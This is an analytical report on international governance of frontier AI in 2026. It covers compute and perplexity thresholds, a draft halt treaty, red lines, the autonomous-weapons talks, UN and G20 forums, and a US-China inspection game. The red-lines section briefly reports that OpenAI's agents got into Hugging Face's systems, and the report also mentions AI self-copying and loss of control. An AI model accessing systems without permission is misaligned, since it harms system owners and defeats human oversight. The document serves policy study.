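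One way around this is to measure the result of training instead of the computing power used. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Better algorithms lower perplexity just as more chips do, so a limit based on perplexity would also account for efficiency gains. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to commit to not crossing common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor their models.

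But perplexity has problems too. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it covers only the first stage of training and ignores the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their perplexity per token look lower (Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a very capable model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it treats every text containing a Z as impossible. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, so they would have to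 read the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues still think that limiting perplexity would help.

It would also be hard to predict how long models would take to reach a limit on perplexity. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity in OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If a limit were set 0.05 below the best current model's log perplexity, models would take more than two years to reach it at the earlier rate but only about four months at the later one, and most treaty bodies need longer than four months to arrange a meeting.

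### The draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. They expect that this could take decades. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders, has a similar text written as treaty articles, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

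The plan bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 require approval and monitoring, while smaller runs are unrestricted. The treaty text also limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 operations. It presumes that anyone who breaks these limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to recognise superintelligence themselves.

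These are very low limits. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would forbid repeating that training run. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

To enforce the limits, any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a facility open to monitoring. By the training formula, 16 such chips running at 40% of peak speed need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, which is too slow to be much use to someone breaking the rules. A hundred hidden groups of 16, working together over the internet, could do it in 18 days if the connection didn't slow them down. At present it would slow them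 down a lot, because the chips in a training run have to exchange huge amounts of data. Research could reduce that slowdown, which is one reason the plan restricts research as well as chips.

The restricted research includes better training algorithms, training across scattered or consumer hardware, new approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and live, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues justify these measures mainly on the grounds that thresholds become outdated as efficiency improves. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, until home computers became dangerous. Efficiency can also improve suddenly, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut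 the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

This argument is sound, but it exposes a weakness in the plan. The research ban can only keep a threshold from becoming outdated once the treaty is in force. If the computation needed for an ability falls sixfold a year, one that takes 10^26 operations will drop below the 10^24 limit in about two years and seven months. Negotiators who took three years over the text would therefore have to lower the limit before anyone signed it. Scher and colleagues accept that delay could make the plan unworkable. They also want to halt development before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards inspectors would have to control everyone who runs the model as well as everyone who trains such models.

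People would die if the halt delayed new medicines. Scher and colleagues concede that the halt gives up benefits, but people could keep using today's models, and the treaty text lets two thirds of the governing council approve exceptions for medicine and self-driving cars. The gene-therapy laboratory might get an exception, but a researcher who needs a better general model would not. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Anyone who accepts that figure has good reason to accept the delay, but someone who puts the chance at one in a million does not, and the UN panel could not give an estimate to settle the disagreement.

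Critics can also object that the plan concentrates power. It gathers the world's AI chips in monitored sites, puts the United States and China in charge at first, and tracks where researchers live. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers. They answer that without a halt, a private company will probably build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a serious reply if superintelligence is coming soon. If it isn't, the world would have created the monitoring powers for nothing, and a government that already persecutes scientists would have new legal grounds to track them.

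Scher and colleagues call the research ban controversial and normally a bad idea, but they say it can be narrow and point to existing secrecy rules for nuclear research. However, the treaty text covers any improvement in methods that makes frontier models more capable or more efficient, which includes much of modern AI research. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because a few people with little equipment may be able to develop a new algorithm, whereas a training run needs a building full of chips.

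The plan also does little about today's dangers. The police who used a language model to select members of a minority could keep that model, and a state preparing to attack its neighbour's power grid could keep its own. A halt would stop these tools from improving, which matters a great deal for preventing loss of control but less for protecting people whom a government is already persecuting.

### Red lines

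Other proposals would prohibit only particular uses and behaviours. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter launched in September 2025, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but leaves the exact list to them. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives examples of things an AI system should never do, including copying itself without permission, breaking into computer systems and helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. Chinese and Western scientists had already agreed on similar red lines in Beijing in March 2024, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

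Governments are about to miss the deadline. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, was still calling for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). That month, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). In late November, Guterres was still asking for common baselines for frontier AI systems and ways to verify their risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026), and he wanted safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

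Red lines require much less of governments than a halt does. The gene-therapy laboratory could keep working and researchers could publish. But dual use still makes the rules hard to word. Security companies break into their customers' computers every day, with permission, to find flaws before criminals do. A ban on AI systems that break into computers would end that work, so the rule has to prohibit only break-ins without the owner's permission, and an inspector then has to find out who gave permission for what.

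A rule about behaviour also doesn't specify what a developer must do before anything goes wrong. When OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, they plainly crossed one of the lines on the World Economic Forum's list, but people learned this only afterwards. A stricter rule would make developers prove in advance that a model will never cross the line. Nobody can currently prove that about a frontier model, so the stricter rule would amount to a halt, and the United States and China would probably resist it for the same reasons. A middle version would require good evidence from tests, but it would have all the weaknesses of those tests.

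A workable agreement would probably combine several kinds of rule. It could require developers to report training runs above a low compute threshold, which members would revise every few months. Biological models would need a lower threshold. Tests could then show which models need restrictions, and bans on particular uses would apply to everyone, including the owners of existing models. The gene-therapy laboratory would have to register its model, let testers examine it and control who uses it, but it could keep designing shells. This would not satisfy Scher and colleagues, because they believe that with superintelligence it could be too late if testers discovered a dangerous ability only after the developer had built it, as would sometimes happen under this agreement.

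## Choosing a forum and a legal form

Once governments know what they want to prohibit, they have to decide where to negotiate and what kind of document to sign. A modest rule, for example, could require an outside laboratory to test whether a frontier model helps novices make a biological weapon before a company releases it.

Governments could put this rule in a binding treaty, so that a member would break international law if it let a company skip the test. But countries have to ratify a treaty after signing it, which often requires a vote in parliament. The Council of Europe's AI convention is still four ratifications short of the number it needs, more than two years after it opened for signature. Governments can make a political commitment much faster, but a new government can drop it just as quickly. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley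 Declaration on AI safety on the first day of a summit in England. Governments could also ask engineers to write a technical standard specifying how many novices take part, what they attempt and what counts as a pass. Nobody would have to follow the standard until a law, a customer or an insurer required it.

Promises without legal force sometimes achieve a lot. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev made a similar promise for the Soviet Union eight days later. The two sides took thousands of warheads out of service sooner than they could have under a treaty. But neither got the right to inspect the other, and American officials later complained that Russia hadn't kept all its promises.

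The voting rule also affects whether a text is adopted. If each of 128 states had a 99% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, the chance of a consensus would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. Under a two-thirds rule, the same text would almost certainly pass. In practice, the objections come from the few states that would lose most from the treaty, so a negotiator usually knows who will object but can't outvote them under consensus. The case for consensus is that outvoting them may achieve little, because a state that loses the vote can refuse to join the treaty.

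Negotiators can usually get two of speed, broad participation and legal force, but rarely all three. The Bletchley Declaration was fast and broad but not binding. The Chemical Weapons Convention is broad and binding, but diplomats discussed a ban for more than twenty years before completing the treaty. The treaties against landmines and cluster munitions were fast and binding, but the largest military powers never joined.

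| Form | Usual speed | Whom it binds | How it fails | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty by consensus | Years or decades | Its members, which may include the major powers | One state blocks or weakens it | Verbs get weaker and deadlines move |
| Treaty among willing states | One to three years | Its members only | The most dangerous states stay out | Members start to leave |
| Political commitment | Days to months | Nobody, legally | Governments ignore it | National laws and budgets don't change |
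| Technical standard | One to several years | Anyone whose law or contract requires it | Companies help write an easy test | Every model passes |
| UN Security Council resolution | Weeks to months | All UN members, if the Council makes it binding | A permanent member vetoes it | No draft reaches a vote |

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have tried to agree on rules for autonomous weapons by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The treaty has worked at least once, in 1995, when members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all later accepted the ban, but they gave up little because they could keep lasers for aiming and measuring distance. Autonomous weapons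 are worth far more to them than blinding lasers were.

CCW members agreed in 2013 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. In 2016 they set up an expert group, the GGE on LAWS, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a treaty by 2026. Members responded a month later by giving the experts until 2026 just to draft "elements of an instrument", according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). They added that this did not prejudge the instrument's nature, so no member had to accept that it would be binding.

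Disputes over procedure took up some of the time. Russia's objection to observers forced CCW members to hold their entire 2023 annual meeting in informal mode, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. The 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* says it was hard to find a delegation willing to chair the 2026 review conference.

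The experts nevertheless produced a substantive draft. The definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The draft of July 2026 would have banned using such a weapon where an army cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. It would also have required human judgement and control, tests in realistic conditions, and weapons whose behaviour people can predict, trace and explain.

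In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but criticised two omissions. The draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, as an earlier version had. Without that limit, an army could program a weapon to attack a bus carrying soldiers, and the weapon might strike after the bus had gone back to carrying civilians. The draft also did not ban autonomous weapons that target people.

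The lack of a ban on targeting people matters most for mass killing. A government that sent drones to kill men of fighting age in one district would be committing a massacre, which is already illegal, but the July draft would not necessarily have outlawed the drones. The ICRC proposed a ban on any autonomous weapon whose target profile represents people. Under this ban, other states could object as soon as an army acquired such a weapon, before it was used. They would still have trouble proving what the weapon was for, since new software can change a drone's target profile overnight.

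The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, called the agreed elements a monumental result. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Both statements are in the UN's automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

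### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A clear majority of states wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen would have accepted a one-year deadline. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* included states in its count that were only open to negotiating such an instrument. Under a two-thirds rule, 86 of 128 votes would have been enough.

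*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon somebody suggested a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed to know what that was. During the night the majority settled for "instrument" instead of "protocol". At about two in the morning the text still required members to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

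The expert group will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument. Only afterwards will states decide, again by consensus, whether it should be binding.

In September, Russia had said that the laws of war already apply fully to weapons that use AI, that there is no convincing argument for more restrictions, and that such weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It wants each state to choose its own methods of human control. At the conference, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. In earlier rounds of the talks, Israel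 had argued that existing law was enough and that autonomous weapons might obey it better than soldiers do.

These arguments have some force, since a drone that reliably recognised ambulances could save lives and a badly written treaty might ban it. But governments that rely on existing law are asking everyone else to trust each army's reviews of its own weapons. If each state also chose its own form of human control, other states would have no common rule to check it against.

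Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist in London, said it cast doubt on whether the whole negotiating framework was viable. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended it as a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had prevented a treaty mandate. His view has some merit, because the new mandate has an end date and Russia and the United States are still taking part, but the critics' argument is stronger. Either country can use its veto again in 2028, and the group no longer has instructions to write any prohibitions. If its first draft in 2027 contains no prohibitions, the talks will have failed well before the deadline.

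### Leaving the consensus forum

After the 2021 CCW review conference failed, UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, compared the situation to the one that led to the landmine and cluster munition treaties. In May 1996, CCW members had tightened the rules on landmines without banning them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa and sign one by the end of 1997. Delegates negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty.

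States banned cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, by the same route. The CCW's 2006 review conference could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited willing states to Oslo three months later. They completed the treaty on 30 May 2008, after a twelve-day conference in Dublin (Dublin Diplomatic Conference on Cluster Munitions, *Final Document*, 2008).

These states quickly got a real ban by leaving. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty may also have influenced states that never joined. The United States, for example, used almost no antipersonnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. It's hard to know how much of this restraint came from the treaty, since American forces fought few wars in which they needed to hold a long front line.

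The United States, Russia, China and India have not joined the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. Russia laid mines across Ukraine after invading in 2022, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and agreed to send landmines in 2024. In 2025, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the landmine treaty. A ban among willing states therefore held up reasonably well until some members felt threatened by a powerful neighbour that had never accepted it.

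A treaty on autonomous weapons could follow the same route. It would bind its members' armies and arms factories and might make other countries reluctant to buy the weapons, but it would not protect anyone from Russian or American drones.

This route looks much worse for frontier models than for landmines. The landmine ban helped even without the great powers because many victims lived in countries that could join the treaty and clear their own fields. But the United States and China held 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025. If both stayed out, a treaty requiring the biological test would directly cover very few of the companies that build frontier models.

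Willing states could still make the test a condition for selling AI services in their markets. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wants every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A company that earns a third of its revenue in the willing states would probably take the test. However, exclusion wouldn't affect a model that a government keeps for its own army, and would have little effect on an open-weight model that anyone can download. The United States might also retaliate with tariffs on behalf of American companies.

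### The United Nations in 2026

The UN General Assembly can act by majority vote, but it can only recommend rules to states. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, and in February 2026 it appointed the members of the scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, over American opposition.

The Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. All UN members can take part, including the many countries that neither build frontier models nor belong to smaller groups such as the G20. The Dialogue covers only civilian uses of AI, and its co-chairs summarise the discussion, so governments don't have to negotiate a text. This makes it easy to attend and hard to veto, but it creates no new obligations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that the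 summer's meetings on AI had exposed a growing split between the two leading powers.

The Security Council has much more legal power. In 2004 it ordered every state, through Resolution 1540, to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups. No state had to ratify a treaty first. The Council could in principle impose the biological test on every country in the same way, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France could veto it.

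On 23 September 2026, three heads of AI companies, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, addressed the Council at a meeting that France had convened. Amodei asked world leaders to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Altman wanted international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels through which governments and companies could share them. Amodei and Altman said their companies would slow down if they saw a threat, although both companies had released new models in the week since the two men first called for slower progress, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

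Most of these requests would not need a treaty. Companies and governments could start sharing incident reports under a political commitment, and engineers could write the tests as a standard. Verification probably would need a treaty, because a government is unlikely to open its laboratories to a rival in return for a non-binding promise.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that concern about controlling AI was no reason to pause its development or constrain it with a new global governance structure. The United States wanted to share the technology's benefits with its allies instead. The day before, Trump had said more bluntly that the country was well ahead of China, meant to stay there, and would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* adds that a country with most of the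 leading developers has less to gain from international oversight than a country with none, a motive that officials don't state openly.

The American position makes sense if global rules would slow American companies while Chinese companies cheated, which could happen without verification. It makes less sense for rules that would bind both countries and let each check the other's compliance. Americans would also be among the first to suffer from a leaked model or an engineered epidemic, wherever it began.

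China didn't offer to accept limits at the meeting either. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised exclusive technology blocs and "digital hegemony", and urged countries to promote open-source models. Such models appeal to countries that can't afford to build their own. But a treaty that encouraged everyone to publish model weights would make the biological test much less useful, because anyone could retrain a model after it had passed.

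Some countries are already organising without the two powers. Two days before the meeting, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 governments in declaring that people must keep control of AI, according to Aguirre. The declaration is a political commitment, but Norway's experience with cluster munitions suggests that a group of this size can start a larger effort.

### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

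The G20 brings together 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. It is much smaller than the UN but includes most of the governments that matter, among them the United States, China, Russia and India. However, it works by consensus and normally issues political statements rather than treaties.

The G20's innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and agreed on a statement on 2 September 2026. In the statement, reproduced on the UK government's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) page, they called on members to develop their own policies and to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while still allowing international discussions. They also endorsed the Carolina Principles, under which governments should apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate and limit new regulation to problems those rules cannot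 address. According to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), the principles also urge countries not to create new regulatory bodies for AI, and would go to the G20's leaders in Florida in December. The ministers' statement does not mention weapons or loss of control.

China joined this consensus, but its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, told the ministers that the UN should be the main channel for setting AI standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026).

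Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, wants to use it for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said that Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports the remark). On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out four elements:

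- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

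The elements on reporting and independent checks describe actions that a company can take and an outsider could verify. The other two describe results that nobody can yet guarantee. The elements also leave a gap when the danger comes from governments themselves. A state that uses AI to persecute a minority is unlikely to treat its own police as bad actors, and the experts would check developers, not ministries.

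Britain has not said that the compact would be a treaty, and the Chapel Hill statement makes one unlikely for now. But the statement leaves room for common standards that each country enforces itself, as in banking regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, a committee of regulators in Basel wrote new rules on how much capital banks must hold, and G20 leaders backed them. The rules had no legal force, but many countries copied them into national law. The weakness is that governments can stall, as the United States and Britain have both done with the last part of the Basel rules.

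The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Florida. If the standards included the biological test, each government could require it at home without a new international body. But Britain would be asking other governments to require the test before it does. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), it has put international agreement ahead of its own AI law. Waiting makes it easier to match British law to whatever the G20 agrees, but another government could ask why it should require a test that Britain doesn't.

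Consensus could weaken the compact phrase by phrase, as it did the mandate on autonomous weapons. The independent check is most at risk because it is the one element that would take some control away from developers and their governments. A final text that kept the word "independent" but let each government appoint the experts would be an early sign of this weakening.

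## Bringing the United States and China into an agreement

A limit on frontier AI can last only if the United States and China both follow it. Together they have most of the computing power in known AI clusters, and no other country could force either of them to stop. If only one accepted a limit, its companies would soon object to waiting while their competitors in the other country continued. The two countries could probably get most others to accept a limit they had both adopted, because the United States strongly influences who can buy advanced chips, and Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models.

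### What each government wants and fears

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in June 2026 that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead, so the United States had to stay ahead (观察者网, *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国*, 2026). By September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026).

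The United States government wants rather little from an agreement. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Bessent listed avoiding misunderstandings, comparing methods for testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgement in command, and having a direct line to warn each other of serious incidents. He also said that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. American officials fear a rule that slows their own companies while Chinese ones cheat.

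Chinese leaders sound keener than American ones to limit AI. On a White House visit in September, Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control, while Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). China still prefers to work through the UN, but its foreign ministry is willing to keep talking to the United States directly (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China also fears being excluded, and when the United States signed an AI supply-chain pact with nine countries in November, Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, objected to "closed and exclusive" circles.

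At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China offered to host in the city. The organisation would share AI technology and coordinate national rules, but the proposal included no limits on frontier models and no inspectors. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at the same conference a year later. It is less clear how far the organisation has moved beyond a proposal. The United States seems very unlikely to join while Trump rejects global governance of AI.

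The country that is behind in AI gives up less by stopping, so Chinese support for a halt would not necessarily mean that China's government is more worried about AI. Suppose the United States has 75 units of computing power and China has 15, which matches their shares in 2025. Freezing both at those levels would preserve a five-to-one American advantage, which Chinese officials would see as locking China into second place. An equal ceiling of 15 units would require the United States to give up four fifths of its capacity and China to give up nothing. Each government can therefore sincerely want safety and still reject the other's idea of a fair limit.

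### A small bargaining game

Part of the difficulty is trust, and a simple game shows how inspection could help. Each government chooses whether to hold back or race, and gets a score that depends on both choices. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one secretly races while the other holds back, the one that races gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, because both run the risks and neither gets ahead.

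Without inspection, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, and that the two countries then go back to racing, so that the cheat gets 1. The average payoff from cheating is

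4 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d

This is more than 3 only while d is below one third, which is a low threshold. A single check with a 30% chance of detecting a secret training run falls just short of it, but two such checks, if independent, have a 51% chance of detecting the run between them.

Clearing the bar isn't quite enough, though, because a government also has to worry that the other is already cheating. Let q be the probability that the other side complies. A government that complies itself gets 3 if the other does too. If the other cheats, it gets 1 when inspectors find out in time and 0 when they don't. Complying is then the better choice when

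q × (3d − 1) > (1 − q) × (1 − d)

If d is one half, each government has to think the other is more likely than not to comply. If d is two thirds, a one-in-four chance of compliance is enough. Better inspection therefore reduces the trust rivals need, but a government that is certain the other will cheat should race no matter how good the inspectors are.

### What the game leaves out

The game's biggest omission is the possibility of a decisive lead. If the first country to build a far more capable AI could dominate the other permanently, cheating might be worth 10 instead of 4. Deterring it would then require a chance of detection above about 78%. The game also gives both countries the same score for an open race. An American official who expects to win that race may value it at more than 3, and then no inspection system could make holding back more attractive. Bessent's speeches suggest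 that he sees the race this way.

The scores also reflect only what governments believe. An official who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand may race even if the true figure is one in ten. Governments can also misjudge each other. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the United States expanded its missile programme. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles and the United States was ahead.

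Other countries limit how long the United States and China can hold back AI development by themselves. If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a country with a fifteenth of the necessary computation could take about eighteen months to reach the level at which the two had stopped. The United States and China would have to bring that country into the agreement, pressure it together or resume development.

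Neither government is a single actor. Private companies build the American frontier models, and one of them could break a limit on training without the president's knowledge. Chinese intelligence might detect the training run but would struggle to tell whether the company had disobeyed the government or the government was cheating. Companies can also lobby against a limit, or for one, as Amodei and Altman did when they called for slower progress.

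### When winning would be a disaster

If both governments believe that whoever wins the AI race will lose control of what it has built, their incentives change, because each expects winning to be as bad as losing.

| Outcome | Score if winning is a prize | Score if winning is a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 0 each |
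| Both race | 1 each | 0 each |

In the right-hand column, nobody gains by cheating, even without inspectors. A government wouldn't race to avoid falling behind either, because racing would not save it. The two countries would mainly need to convince each other that they both believed this. If only one did, the other would still expect to gain by racing and would do so. They would also need some protection against reckless companies and third countries.

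Speeches are poor evidence of whether a government fears winning the AI race or sees winning as a prize, because any government can talk about human control without giving anything up. A sacrifice that makes sense only if the government fears winning would be better evidence, such as holding back its own strongest system before its rival agreed to do the same. Such a government would also have good reason to give the rival its safety methods and an honest account of its own accidents, because an AI that escaped in the rival's country would hurt both. A government that wanted the prize would be inclined to hide its accidents. Export controls on chips don't help to distinguish the two, because either kind of government might want to slow its rival down.

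By this standard, the United States is acting as though winning is a prize. It has kept building, and in November Trump again opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China is harder to judge because it would give up less by holding back. An offer to open its data centres to foreign inspectors would be much better evidence than Xi's statements.

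### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Bessent said American and Chinese leaders had never met so often in one year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

At the first summit, held in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the two leaders agreed to start talks between their governments on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) thought that the meeting had helped to bring AI into a more pragmatic dialogue and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was less sure what the new channels would deliver.

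The talks began in September as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This was convenient because those officials already met regularly. But it also made AI part of the same negotiations as tariffs, so either side could make concessions on AI in exchange for something else, or suspend the AI talks during an unrelated dispute.

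Xi then visited Washington, and by 26 September both governments had published statements about AI. Both texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange would happen "by November" according to the White House and "in November" according to the Chinese text. The White House also called the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text kept "artificial intelligence".

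Those differences are small. The dialogue and the channel are the firmest results of the year because both governments put them in writing, but they are political commitments, and neither passage defined an incident. The governments also promised a memorandum on preventing military crises, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs (Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

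The November dialogue was supposed to supply the details. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what the dialogue might cover, based on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators. The two countries would first try to agree on what counts as a serious risk or a severe loss of control. Then they would settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what should happen if a country failed to report one. The list is sensible and more demanding than anything in the September texts.

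But the foreign ministry would not give a date when a reporter asked in October. By 17 November the talks were still only "due", and public statements had not explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

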